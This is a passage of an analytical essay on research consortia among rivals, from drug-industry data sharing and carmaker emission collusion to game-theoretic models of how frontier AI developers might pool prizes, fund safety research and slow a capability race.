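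That April, ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, announced the SNP Consortium, which would find the markers and give them away. The companies were AstraZeneca, Bayer, Bristol Myers Squibb, Glaxo Wellcome, Hoechst Marion Roussel, Hoffmann-La Roche, Novartis, Pfizer, Searle and SmithKline Beecham. In a briefing for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), The SNP Consortium (1999) set out a two-year budget of $44 million, with $3 million from each company and $14 million from the Wellcome Trust. The whole budget was less than the £30 million minimum that Genset was reportedly asking for two traits. Even so, the agreement offered little direct profit to any of the ten companies, and Russo, in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*, credits the Wellcome Trust's money with helping to draw them in.

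The consortium aimed to find 300,000 SNPs in two years and map at least 150,000 of them to the genome. It hired three genome centres to find the markers and a fourth to map them, and it could move work away from a centre that missed its quarterly targets. Members had little room to free-ride because they owed a fixed sum of money and could withdraw only if the project underperformed, whereas SEMATECH relied on engineers whom its members chose to send. According to *Openness as infrastructure*, the consortium had released 1.4 million SNPs by the end of 2001 and eventually 1.8 million, at a cost of more than $50 million.

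The consortium wanted to keep the markers free of patents. If it published a SNP before mapping it, somebody else might map it and claim a patent, but if it waited, another company might find the same SNP and file first. It therefore planned to file provisional patent applications on all its new SNPs in bundles, which fixed the date of each discovery without making it public. It would then convert these into full applications and, once it had mapped the SNPs and was ready to release them, into statutory invention registrations. Filing one of these in the United States meant giving up the right to enforce a patent, but the registration still counted against later attempts to patent the same thing. Members received the SNPs at the same time as everyone else.

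A made-up example shows how publishing the markers affected the race for patents. Suppose ten drug companies all need a set of markers, and whoever patents it can charge each of them 9. The patent is worth 90, so several biotechnology companies race for it. If the drug companies instead pay 3 each to find and publish the markers first, each saves 6 and nobody can patent the markers. The biotechnology companies don't have to agree to this, whereas a consortium that shared the prize would have to include every company that could win the patent. Sturdy reports that by 2005 even the most confident rivals saw little point in keeping their own SNPs private.

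The drug companies went on competing to turn the markers into medicines. Progress Educational Trust's *Consortium to map SNPs for clinical application* reported that they hoped research using the free map would lead to a discovery they could patent, such as a new drug. The consortium ended the race for SNPs by mapping them faster than everyone else, not by slowing research down, and its free map made it easier for any company to start looking for drugs.

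### Proteins and disease data

The Structural Genomics Consortium applied the same approach to a later step in drug development. It began in 2003 with money from the Wellcome Trust, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Canadian funders. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and chemists can design them more easily if they know the protein's three-dimensional shape. The consortium's laboratories work out the shapes of medically important human proteins and publish them without seeking patents. Its funders can nominate proteins for study in confidence, so their rivals don't learn which ones they are interested in.

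The laboratories released more than a thousand structures in the first decade. They also began publishing chemical probes, which are molecules that block one protein so that researchers can see what it does. The research institute RAND Europe evaluated the consortium in 2014 and found that companies valued being able to explore risky areas of biology without first negotiating over patents. But it is hard to say how many drugs the structures have led to, because there are many steps between a structure and a medicine.

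The NIH, ten drug companies and several charities started the US Accelerating Medicines Partnership in 2014, with about $230 million over five years for research on Alzheimer's disease, type 2 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. Company scientists worked alongside public ones and could have used the results before anyone else saw them, but the companies agreed not to use the partnership's discoveries in their own drug research until the data were public. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, kept a head start of six to nine months on new equipment.

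By the end of its first phase, the Alzheimer's project had proposed more than 500 possible drug targets (genes or proteins a drug might act on) and listed them on a public website. A company still has to pick a target, design a molecule and pay for years of trials, and it keeps the patent if the drug works.

### Pooling data that nobody else may see

Companies have been much less willing to share their own archives. Over decades they have worked out the structures of very many proteins with candidate drugs attached, and publishing these would show rivals what they are working on. These structures would be valuable for training AI models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. The main public archive holds more than 240,000 structures, but Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* puts the number that contain an approved or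 experimental drug at only about 10,600.

Apheris, a Berlin company, runs a system that lets drug companies train a model together without showing each other their data, a method called federated learning. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson started the project in March 2025. In October, Reuters' *Bristol Myers, Takeda to pool data for AI-based drug discovery* (2025) reported that Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex were joining. Each company starts with a copy of OpenFold3, an open model from a laboratory at Columbia University, and trains it for a few steps on its own structures and its own computers. It sends out only the resulting changes to the model. The system combines the five sets of changes and returns an updated model to every company, and the cycle repeats.

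Each company used 16 processors for about a month, according to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. Every round waited for the slowest company, mainly so that all five would contribute equally. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives the results on 1,056 private structures that the companies had kept out of the training. The share in which the model placed the drug molecule correctly rose from 28.9 to 46.8 percent. The joint model was also about ten percentage points ahead of the best public model tested. It beat every model trained on a single company's data, which explains why rivals would join. These figures come from Apheris, which sells the system.

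Equal computing time prevents only the simplest kind of free-riding. The companies agreed on common quality standards, but each had to check its own structures because the arrangement was meant to keep them private. A member could hold back its most valuable structures and still receive the joint model.

Unlike the SNP Consortium, the five companies kept the result to themselves. The members of each project own the model it produces, and Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* quotes a report in *Nature* that there were no plans to offer it to anyone else. The original OpenFold3, however, is free for all, and drug companies helped pay for that too. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that the OpenFold project had probably used about $17 million of donated computing power, or less than $500,000 each when split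 37 ways. The companies did not want to depend on Google, which had restricted commercial use of AlphaFold 3. Understanding AI suspects that they would have preferred an exclusive model, and that openness was a compromise with the academics building it.

The network now has nine members, and four of them have begun training a model that predicts how tightly a molecule binds to its target. This work is closer to a finished drug than anything the SNP Consortium published. Each company will still own any drug it finds with the model.

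### The pool that vaccine makers refused

In May 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked companies to share the product itself. It launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP), through which owners of vaccines, tests and treatments could license their patents, know-how and data to other manufacturers. WHO's *What is C-TAP* describes the licences as voluntary and non-exclusive. An owner could keep selling its product and might collect royalties, but would no longer be the only seller.

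Drug company leaders rejected WHO's COVID-19 patent-sharing pool the day before its launch. FDAnews' *Pharma CEOs Slam WHO's Patent Sharing Pool for COVID-19 Products* reports that Albert Bourla of Pfizer called the pool "nonsense" and said it would be dangerous to take intellectual property from companies that were investing billions. At the same press briefing, the head of AstraZeneca said he was not aware of the proposal, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *AstraZeneca, Pfizer, IFPMA on the WHO COVID-19 Pool* (2020). Thomas Cueni, head of the industry's international federation, argued that know-how mattered more than patents. In its statement, the federation pointed to other international collaborations that companies had joined (IFPMA, 2020). Anderson's *WHO Secures First COVID-19 Vaccine Licence from Private Pharmaceutical Company* (2023) reports that Pfizer, BioNTech and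 Moderna later refused to take part, citing the cost and risk of developing vaccines.

Cueni's point about know-how is true of vaccines, which are hard to make from a patent alone, but the pool also covered know-how, so this isn't a reason to stay out of it. The argument from cost and risk is better. A company that shares its vaccine if it wins, but bears the whole loss if it fails, does worse on average than one that keeps both its gains and its losses. The pool resembled the arrangement in which only the winner among A, B and C gives 30 to the public, which gives developers little reason to sign. In May 2020 nobody knew whose vaccine would work, so companies might have seen some value in an agreement that also paid those whose vaccines failed, which the WHO's pool did not. The argument is weaker where governments had already taken on much of the risk. Knowledge Ecology International notes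 that AstraZeneca had reportedly received $1.2 billion from an American agency.

A year after the launch, the WHO's director-general was still "holding the door open" for the big companies (UN News, 2021). Spain's public research council made the first contribution, an antibody test, in November 2021. In May 2022 the NIH licensed 11 technologies, including the stabilised spike protein used in existing vaccines (Medicines Patent Pool, 2022). No private company joined until August 2023, when Medigen of Taiwan licensed its vaccine. That week the Spanish council also added a prototype vaccine and the University of Chile added another antibody test, bringing the total to five licences by Anderson's count.

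For *Make pooling work to end pandemics*, Hochberger (2022) interviewed 21 people involved with the pool or affected by it, and all of them said it had too little money, staff and political support. Better funding would probably have brought in more public laboratories like those that joined after their governments encouraged them. It is less likely to have changed the minds of the large companies, since their leaders dismissed the pool before they could see how it performed. Hochberger recommends that governments make sharing a condition of research funding from the start, because it is harder to impose once a product exists.

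### Why they share some things and not others

| Project | What members pooled | Who could use the result | What each company kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNP Consortium | Money for genetic markers | Everyone at once | Any drug it developed |
| Structural Genomics Consortium | Money for protein structures and probes | Everyone | Any drug, and its reasons for nominating a protein |
| Accelerating Medicines Partnership | Money, staff and disease data | Everyone, with no early use by members | Any drug it developed |
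| Joint protein models | Training on private structures | Members of that project | Its structures and any drug |
| COVID-19 pool | Rights to finished products | Licensed manufacturers | Its own sales, without exclusivity |

Drug companies seem to favour open research inputs when they fear that somebody else will own them and charge for access. The usual explanation, that companies share the inputs to research and compete on products, fits the table well, but companies don't always share inputs. In 1993, according to Sturdy, SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for exclusive access to one biotechnology company's collection of gene tags, short DNA sequences that identify genes. Merck responded the next year by paying university researchers to publish the same kind of data. By 1999, SmithKline Beecham was helping to pay for free SNPs. Sturdy calls the decision to put genetic data in the public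 domain essentially defensive, since it kept biotechnology companies from gaining power over the large drug makers.

Companies do sometimes share the earnings from a finished drug. Pfizer and BioNTech, which both refused to join the WHO's pool, split the gross profit from their COVID-19 vaccine equally. They agreed to work together in March 2020, before either knew whether the vaccine would succeed. BioNTech had the technology, and Pfizer could handle large trials and mass manufacturing, so each needed the other to win. Moderna was not part of the deal, and the partners had as much reason to beat it as a single company would have had.

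In 2009 GSK and Pfizer combined their HIV drug businesses in a joint company called ViiV Healthcare. GSK started with 85 percent and Pfizer with 15 percent, but the shares could change depending on which side's experimental drugs succeeded, so each company still gained something by outperforming the other. The market leader, Gilead, stayed outside, as Boeing did when the Europeans formed Airbus. Drug companies have shared profits with a partner that helps to earn them, but neither of these deals included all the leading rivals.

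Frontier developers would find it harder than drug companies to separate inputs from products, because they sell a frontier model to customers and also use it to write code and do research for the next one. They could share safety tests or data about accidents and still compete on everything that earns money, much as drug companies do. The SNP Consortium's method would suit their customers better. Companies that expect to pay a few frontier developers for access could fund an open model, as drug companies did with OpenFold, and so reduce what the leader can charge. But the open model would have to be close to the best available to reduce the reward for leading by much, and publishing it would also give everyone any dangerous abilities it had.

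## When has joint research been used to hold back a technology?

SEMATECH and the drug consortia mostly helped their members work faster, but rivals have also used joint research to slow a technology down. The US government accused American car makers of this in 1969, the European Commission fined German car makers for it in 2021, and two economists found a similar effect in a nineteenth-century pool of sewing-machine patents. These cases are the clearest evidence that sharing can remove the reward for being first. But the car makers were sharing work on equipment to protect the public from exhaust fumes, so any delay did harm.

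### Smog and the 1955 agreement

In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, found that sunlight turns petrol vapour and nitrogen oxides into smog. His work pointed to cars as a major cause, and California officials pressed carmakers to clean them up. In response, the members of the Automobile Manufacturers Association, who built about 99 percent of American cars, trucks and buses, agreed in July 1955 to share all their technical data on pollution controls and to let one another use their patents without royalties.

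This left an inventor with little to gain by being first. American companies built about 8.6 million passenger cars in 1966. If a company that sold 2 million of them had owned the patent on a legally required device and charged its rivals $2 a car, it would have collected about $13 million a year. Under the agreement, it would have collected nothing. It could not have advertised its lead either. Judge Manuel Real of the US District Court for the Central District of California described in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) how the makers had agreed not to publish results or offer a device to the public unless all consented.

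Carmakers could expect little reward from buyers for adding exhaust controls. Representative Phillip Burton placed a leaked Justice Department memorandum in the Congressional Record (1971). According to the memorandum, a Los Angeles County official had asked Detroit about the controls, and a senior executive had replied, "will that device sell more cars?" The head of fuels research at General Motors wrote that the company could hope for a return on such devices only if a law required them. A carmaker that went first would mainly have shown regulators that the device worked, and every carmaker would then have had to pay for one.

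The Justice Department sued the carmakers in January 1969 under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Fifteen states repeated its allegations in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). The states alleged that since 1953 the carmakers had agreed not to compete in researching, making or installing pollution controls. They said an outside inventor that licensed one carmaker had to offer the others the same deal, so none could gain a lead through an exclusive license. They also said the carmakers had agreed to install devices only on a date they all accepted.

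The first disputed device, crankcase ventilation, was a simple system that fed unburned petrol back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10, according to TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. Carmakers had fitted it in California from the 1961 models. The states alleged that in 1961 the makers agreed to hold it back elsewhere until the 1963 models, although they could have fitted it a year earlier and some were willing to. The makers allegedly agreed in late 1962 to delay an improved version too. The Justice Department also accused executives of lying when they said it would be "technologically impossible" to put exhaust controls on all 1966 models.

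Companies outside the car industry upset that last plan. In June 1964 California approved four exhaust systems that such companies had developed, and the car makers fitted exhaust controls to their 1966 models after all. They rejected the systems of two of these companies, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry, and used two of their own. The agreement covered nearly every company that could put a device on a new car, but not everyone who could invent one. Once California was ready to require exhaust controls, outsiders had a market to compete for. But they won few sales, and the Justice Department's lawyers thought this had discouraged them from further research.

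The makers denied wrongdoing. In General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint*, they and their association argued that they had started the joint programme under pressure from California officials, and that the industry needed a common way to measure emissions. They said normal competition could not work for equipment that raised a car's price without making it easier to sell. Other companies could join the patent agreement, and the makers had installed crankcase devices before any law required them. These are good reasons to share research, but they don't explain why the makers needed a common installation date. The date was public by December 1961, when Commercial Motor's *U.S. Anti-pollution Drive* reported that the association's board had agreed on crankcase devices for all American vehicles from the following autumn. The dispute was about whether any maker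 would otherwise have installed them earlier.

No court settled that question. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without bringing criminal charges, although the lawyers who wrote the leaked memorandum wanted them. The civil suit ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, an order that the parties negotiate and a judge approves without deciding who was right. The makers refused to admit liability, according to the same court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969). The decree barred them from sharing confidential emission technology and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed the decree to allow lawful joint research, but still barred the makers from jointly delaying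 installation or restricting one another's choice of installation date. The modified judgment expired after five years.

States and cities also sued to make the car companies fit devices to cars they had already sold. Real dismissed their claims in 1973, and an appeals court agreed. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976), the appeals judges reasoned that antitrust law protects competition, and the harm here was to the air. Real had assumed for the sake of argument that the makers agreed on some delay, but the plaintiffs no longer planned to prove any specific delay.

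The case is therefore good evidence of how such an agreement can work, but weaker evidence of how much it slowed the carmakers. Some rivalry survived, since Chrysler insisted on redesigning the engine instead of adding a device. The plaintiffs conceded that the carmakers were "competing like crazy" after the decree, which suggests the agreement had restrained them. But the federal government was also tightening its emission limits in those years, which may explain some of the competition.

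### Clean diesel engines

The European case is better established, because the companies admitted their part. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, and makers can remove most of them by injecting AdBlue, a solution of urea in water, from a separate tank into the exhaust. If a tank holds 16 litres and is refilled only at a service every 16,000 kilometres, the car can use at most 1 litre per 1,000 kilometres, even if a larger dose would clean the exhaust better. A maker that wanted a cleaner car had to find room for a bigger tank or ask drivers to refill it more often.

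Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed these choices at regular technical meetings. Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech* dates the collusion to 2009–2014. The Commission found that the makers had agreed on tank sizes and refill distances, settled on a shared estimate of average AdBlue use, and exchanged confidential information. This assured each maker that the others would not compete by making exhaust much cleaner than the law required. Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition chief, said they "possessed the technology to reduce harmful emissions beyond what was legally required", according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021).

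Each of these companies could lawfully have decided on its own to do no more than the law required, but it was illegal for them to agree on it together. EU competition rules forbid rivals from agreeing to limit technical development as well as to fix prices, so the Commission did not need to show that anyone had paid more for a car. Buyers had lost the chance of a cleaner car, or of one that needed refilling less often. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) explains that this was the first time the Commission had treated collusion on technical development as a cartel, and that it cut all the fines by 20 percent because the theory was new.

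Volkswagen still had to pay €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided its entire fine of about €727 million because it had told the Commission about the cartel. All the companies acknowledged their involvement, according to the Commission's announcement, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*. The Commission did not have to work out how much cleaner their cars would otherwise have been, so the size of the effect is unknown here too.

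The Commission did not object to other parts of the same collaboration, namely a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks, discussions of quality standards for the fluid, and joint development of dosing software. A standard filler neck lets drivers use any pump and leaves each maker free to clean its exhaust as thoroughly as it likes, whereas an agreed tank size and refill distance restrict that choice. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* concludes more generally that rivals may cooperate to meet environmental goals if this helps competition, but may not use such cooperation as cover for a cartel.

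### The sewing-machine pool

A patent pool is a group of patent owners that license their patents as a package. The first in the United States was the Sewing Machine Combination, which three leading manufacturers, including Singer, formed in 1856 with the inventor Elias Howe after years of suing one another. It lasted until 1877. In theory, pools should encourage innovation because members spend less on lawsuits and other companies can license all the patents they need in one place.

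*Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser, 2009) compares patenting before, during and after the pool. Companies that have stopped suing each other may keep inventing but patent less, so Lampe and Moser also tracked how many stitches a minute the machines could sew. Both measures were evidence against the theory. Innovation by members and outsiders slowed as soon as the pool formed and recovered only after it dissolved, and patenting fell especially among members.

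This fits the version of Kamien, Muller and Zang's research model in which companies that share everything but set their own budgets do less research. But the members didn't share everything, and this was only one pool. It also began as a patent war ended and closed when its last important patent expired, which could itself have revived innovation. In a follow-up study, *Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation* (2011), Lampe and Moser found signs that the pool had discouraged work on the technology it covered and shifted research to substitutes.

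Lampe and Moser's study of 20 American industries in the 1930s is harder to explain away. The New Deal government tolerated pools that it would normally have challenged. They compared patenting in fields that a pool covered with patenting in related fields that it did not, before and after the pool formed. Patenting fell by 16 percent in response to a pool, according to Written Description's *Lampe & Moser on Patent Pools* (2012). The decline came mainly from fields where competitors had pooled substitute technologies. Frontier developers' models are close substitutes, so a pool of their patents or methods could have a similar effect.

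### How often joint research hides collusion

These cases came to light because someone investigated or confessed, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is. In *Collusion through Joint R&D*, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014) looked for signs of it in the market shares of companies that had registered joint ventures under the 1984 American law on joint research.

Suppose two members of a research venture and one outsider each sell 100 units. If the research lowers the members' costs and they keep competing, they might sell 120 each while the outsider drops to 90, raising their joint market share from 67 to 73 percent. If they instead use their meetings to restrict output and raise prices, they might sell 80 each while the outsider expands to 110, reducing their share to 59 percent. A falling share is therefore a sign of collusion, but a rising share doesn't rule it out, because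 large cost savings could hide it.

Duso and colleagues found signs of collusion over sales where direct competitors belonged to several of the same research ventures and so formed large networks. Ventures among companies that didn't compete with one another seemed to make their members more efficient. However, rivals that collude on sales may still race in research.

Michelle Sovinsky, who earlier published as Michelle Goeree, and Eric Helland used a change in US policy to test whether companies join research ventures only for the research. In 1993 the Justice Department made it easier for the first cartel member who confessed to escape punishment, as Daimler later did in Europe. This made cartels riskier but did not change the scientific value of joint research, so companies that joined ventures only for the research should have kept joining as before. Sovinsky and Helland studied ventures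 formed from 1986 to 2001 and found that the probability of joining one fell by about a third among telecommunications companies and among makers of computers and semiconductors, and by 27 percent among oil refiners.

They concluded that some ventures had helped their members collude. Some companies may have begun to avoid innocent meetings that could look suspicious, so the fall does not mean that a third of the ventures were cartels. Both studies still suggest that authorities should look harder at joint research among direct rivals who meet often, which would include a consortium of frontier developers.

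### When the technology itself is dangerous

A smog device costs the car maker money but benefits everyone, so car makers acting alone have too little reason to install one early. An agreement to wait makes this worse. If frontier AI is as dangerous as Gan assumes, each developer instead moves too fast because much of the danger falls on others, so an agreement to wait can make the public safer.

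The terms the states described in 1970 could serve either purpose. If frontier developers shared their methods without royalties, announced nothing without one another's consent and released new systems on a common date, none would gain much by finishing early. But they would find such terms much harder to keep than the car makers did. A car maker gave up little by waiting, because customers did not want the device, whereas a frontier developer that waited might lose customers to a rival.

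Frontier developers also make protective technology, such as tests for dangerous abilities and safeguards against misuse, and could agree to hold that back. An agreement not to train a larger model until its predecessor had passed certain tests would delay the danger, but an agreement not to test more thoroughly than the law required would repeat the diesel agreement. The same engineers could make both agreements at the same meeting, and their companies could call both cooperation on safety. In 1955 James Zeder, a vice president of Chrysler, described the joint work on smog in the same way, as a means of solving a public problem "quicker" by sharing knowledge.

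Governments and the public therefore have to be able to tell whether companies are holding back a dangerous technology or a protective one, and for years they could not do so in either car case. The states said they did not know of the alleged conspiracy until the government sued in 1969, and the Commission learned of the diesel cartel from Daimler. Higher profits would not be a reliable clue, because in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, companies that agree to do less research can earn more whether or not their technology is dangerous.

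A consortium's members will find it harder to hide an agreement to hold back safeguards if they must publish what they agree to delay and if each may release safety findings without the others' consent. Requiring members to answer regulators separately, as the 1969 decree did, would also help, because a regulator that hears only one agreed account can't learn that some members think a safeguard is ready.

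In the smog case, California also had evidence from outside companies, which had built exhaust controls while the car makers were calling them impossible. A slowdown of dangerous AI would have to stop outsiders from building the same systems, which would remove much of this check on the members' claims. Inspectors would then need access to the members' unreleased models and test results to find out whether a delay was reducing the danger or only saving the members money.

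## Who would join, who would stay outside, and who would do the work?

A consortium meant to slow frontier AI would probably have outsiders, as the car makers' agreement did, and developers can choose whether to join. Their choice depends largely on how the members plan to divide the work.

### Two members and one outsider

In the earlier contest, three developers can spend any amount on speed, and each one's chance of winning a prize of 90 equals its share of the total spending. If all three race, each spends 20 and nets 10 on average. In a second case, A and B form a consortium and C stays outside. A and B split the prize equally if either wins, but each still decides its own spending.

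If A spends 1 more, the pair's chance of winning rises by C's spending divided by the square of total spending. Winning is worth only 45 to A, so A stops adding money when 45 times that fraction equals 1. Winning is worth the full 90 to C, so C stops when 90 times the pair's spending, divided by the same square, equals 1. Both conditions hold only if C spends twice as much as A and B together. If the pair spends *y*, total spending is 3*y*, and C's condition becomes 90*y* / 9*y*² = 1, which gives *y* = 10. A and B spend 5 each and C spends 20. The pair wins one time in three, so A and B each net 15 − 5 = 10, and C nets 60 − 20 = 40.

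A and B have gained nothing by joining, and C is 30 better off. But if one management sets the pair's spending to maximise their joint earnings, the pair values victory at 90, just as C does, so each side spends the same amount, *y*. Total spending is 2*y*, and 90*y* / 4*y*² = 1 gives *y* = 22.5.

| Arrangement | Each member spends | Outsider spends | Total spending | Each member nets | Outsider nets |
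|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | – | 20 each | 60 | – | 10 each |
| A and B share, each sets its own spending | 5 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A and B share under one management | 11.25 | 22.5 | 45 | 11.25 | 22.5 |
| All three share the whole prize | 0 | – | 0 | 30 | – |

Both pairs reduce total spending on speed. But if the danger depends on the fastest developer, the first pair leaves it unchanged, because C still spends 20, and the second increases it slightly.

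The last column shows what C would earn by leaving a full consortium. If A and B keep sharing but set their own budgets, C would earn 40 outside compared with 30 inside, so it leaves. If A and B act under one management, C would earn only 22.5 outside, so it stays. Leaving is attractive in the first case because A and B free-ride on each other, which makes them weaker competitors.

As the group grows, putting it under one management stops being enough to keep members from leaving. A lone outsider facing the group as a single rival always nets 22.5 in this contest, while an equal share of the prize shrinks with each new member, to 22.5 with four developers and 18 with five. *When does universal peace prevail?* (Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran, 2002) uses costs that rise faster than spending and finds the same threshold. If the remaining members stay coordinated, a member gains by leaving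 only when there are five or more contestants.

C's gain from staying outside depends on A and B staying together. In a three-player version with a prize of 90, C would get 33.75 outside a loosely run pair, while A and B would get 19.7 each. But A and B would get 20 each by racing separately, so they would split up, leaving C with 20 as well. C does better to stay in and take 30. When players propose groups in turn and foresee one another's choices, the only outcome is a consortium of everyone. This depends on A and B being willing to race again. If racing might cause a catastrophe, they would be reluctant to restart it just to punish C, and C, knowing this, might stay outside.

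Two developers have even less reason to ally if they would later fight over the winnings. *Olson vs. Coase* models conflicts among three parties in which allies who win must then compete with each other for the prize, and finds that no two of the three gain by allying. Two frontier developers would be in that position if they shared research until they were ahead and left the division of profits for later.

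### Sharing the work

Free-riding inside a consortium is hard to fix by dividing the money differently. Suppose A, B and C can each spend 10 on a project that is worth 24 to the group. If they split the proceeds equally, each member gets back only 8 from its own project, so nobody does one, even though each project would leave the group 14 better off.

The members could agree to punish slacking, but the penalties would leave some money over, and any member who received it would have less reason to work. If one member skips its project, the total falls from 72 to 48. The others can see the total but not who slacked, so the rule has to cut everyone's payment by at least 10 to make slacking unprofitable. Cuts of 10 take 30 from the three members, but the total has fallen by only 24, so 6 is left over.

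*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) shows that this difficulty is general: if a team always divides exactly what it produces, no way of dividing it leads every member to put in the efficient amount of work. Holmstrom's remedy is a principal, someone outside the team who runs the payment scheme and can keep money when results are poor. In the example, the principal would pay each member 24 when the total is 72 and at most 14 when it is 48, keeping the remaining 6 or more. A government could play that part by matching members' dues and withdrawing its money when the joint work fell short.

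The proof assumes that payments can depend only on the team's total output, as Border explains in *Moral hazard in teams*. A consortium that can measure what each member contributes can pay for it. If members dislike risk, the team can also do without the principal. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, describes a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one member when results are poor, so the money stays in the group. A frontier developer's shareholders would probably not agree to that.

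When consortium members are racing, free-riding has a benefit because they put less effort into winning. Nitzan (1991), in *Collective Rent Dissipation*, studied groups competing for a fixed prize and treated free-riding as a possible advantage because it reduces wasteful spending on the contest. Developers A and B cut their combined spending on speed from 40 to 10 when they shared the prize and kept separate budgets. That reduction is welcome if frontier AI is dangerous. But if they share the benefits of safety research in the same way, they will skimp on that too.

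A consortium therefore has to fund capability and safety research differently. Members can split the prize equally, so that nobody gains much by rushing, but safety research needs a separate fund with mandatory contributions. Dividing the prize according to each member's capability research would bring back the incentive to race.

One source of money for the fund is a levy on capability research. Suppose A, B and C are racing and each must pay 50 cents into a safety fund for every dollar it spends on that research. Because capability research now costs 50% more, each spends 13.3 on it instead of 20 and pays 6.7 into the fund. Each still pays 20 in total and still nets 10. Capability spending falls by a third, the fund has 20 for safety research, and no developer is worse off. But if C refuses to pay while A and B still do, C nets 22.5 and A and B net 5.6 each. The levy also raises less as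 members pool more of the prize, because they spend less on capability research, so a consortium that pooled the whole prize would need fixed dues.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a similar charge on cooperation. An independent matchmaker would find frontier developers with complementary computing power, data or methods, arrange a deal between them and take a fee. Because such deals speed up development, the fee would equal the expected extra damage from AGI arriving sooner, and would fund research on keeping AI under human control. Developers would join voluntarily as long as the fee was lower than the cost of finding and negotiating with a partner themselves.

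Kapelko's proposal works only if the money buys safety. He assumes some of it will leak into capabilities, since research intended to make a model more reliable can also make it more powerful. Above a certain level of leakage, each deal adds more danger than it removes, so a matchmaker who arranges more deals makes things worse. He concludes that the hard part of getting started is finding safety projects that don't speed up the race, rather than raising the first money. A and B would face the same problem with their fund.

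Separate safety funding is still useful once members share the prize. In Gan's model, developers that don't compete for a prize face a 12 percent risk of catastrophe if they put 5 percent of their computing power into safety research. The risk falls to about 10 percent if they put in 10 percent, and to about 8 percent if they put in 25 percent. They also do more capability research as safety improves, but far less than racing developers do.

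### What the leader would want

A, B and C have been equals so far. Suppose instead that A is ahead, and every dollar it spends on speed does as much as two dollars from B or C. If they race, A spends 21.6 and the others spend 14.4 each. A wins 60 percent of the time and nets 32.4 on average, while B and C net 3.6 each. So A would turn down an equal split of 30, even though it would no longer have to spend anything on speed.

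A would do even better by staying outside. It would net 57.6 against a loosely run consortium of B and C, and 40 if B and C were under one management. Boeing, with its profitable 747, had a similar reason to be unenthusiastic about an equal share in a joint superjumbo.

The leader is reluctant to accept an equal share, but it might accept a larger one. If A received 60 and the others 15 each, A would get more than in any of the alternatives. So would B and C, who can expect no more than 5.4 each without A. Sharing stops everyone from spending on speed, which always leaves enough to pay the leader what it would have earned alone.

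Weighted shares depend on the developers agreeing about who leads. If A, B and C each believe they are ahead, each will want at least 32.4, for a total of 97.2, which is more than the prize of 90. Weights also have to be final. If the members adjust them after each new model, a developer can raise its share by getting ahead, which brings back the race. Similarly, if everyone knows that negotiations will start in a year, the developers have a year to improve their positions.

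Developers would find it easier to sign before anyone knew who would lead. If each of the three thinks it has an equal chance of ending up in A's position, it expects 13.2 from the race, the average of 32.4, 3.6 and 3.6. An equal split would give each more than twice that, and they would not need to argue over weights. Pfizer and BioNTech made their vaccine deal at a similarly early stage. Frontier developers already have some idea of who is ahead, so the best they could do now is to pool the gains from systems nobody has built yet, where the current ranking is a weaker guide to who will win.

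An experiment at the University of Munich suggests that the most determined competitors are the least willing to join. In *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2013), 231 people, mostly students, competed in groups of three for 450 tokens under the rules of the simple contest. In half of the rounds, a computer decided whether two of the players would be allies who shared the prize. In the other half, those two players voted on it, and chance decided if they disagreed. Between 49 and 63 percent of the votes were for an alliance, depending on which choice carried a small fee.

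In an experiment by Herbst and colleagues, players who spent more than average when competing alone were less likely to vote for an alliance. When the computer forced them into one, they spent even more and their partners spent less. The researchers think these players avoided alliances because they expected partners to exploit them. These players differed in their willingness to spend, not in technical ability, so the result applies best to a frontier developer that cares unusually strongly about winning.

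Allies in the experiment free-rode less than the theory predicts. They won 47 to 48 percent of their contests, while allies who cared only about money would have won a third. Allies who had chosen each other spent more than those paired by the computer, but their opponent also spent more, so they didn't win noticeably more often and they earned less (40.4 tokens compared with 46.8). A consortium formed by choice may therefore work harder than one imposed by a government, but it may also provoke more effort from outsiders.

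### Slowing down alone

A leader that refuses to share could still promise to slow down on its own. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) states the usual objection, that a rival will press ahead. Gan calculates how much such a promise would achieve among three developers. One cuts capability research from 50 percent of its computing power to 0.06 percent, the level that a common rule would set. The other two then choose whatever levels suit them.

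The restrained developer's two rivals would slow down a little, from 50 to 35 percent, because they would be competing mainly with each other and speed would be slightly less valuable to them. The restrained developer would arrive about four years after them, and by Gan's formula its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in a hundred. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. If the same limit applied to all three, the risk would fall to 6 percent, so one developer's restraint would achieve only 27 percent of that reduction.

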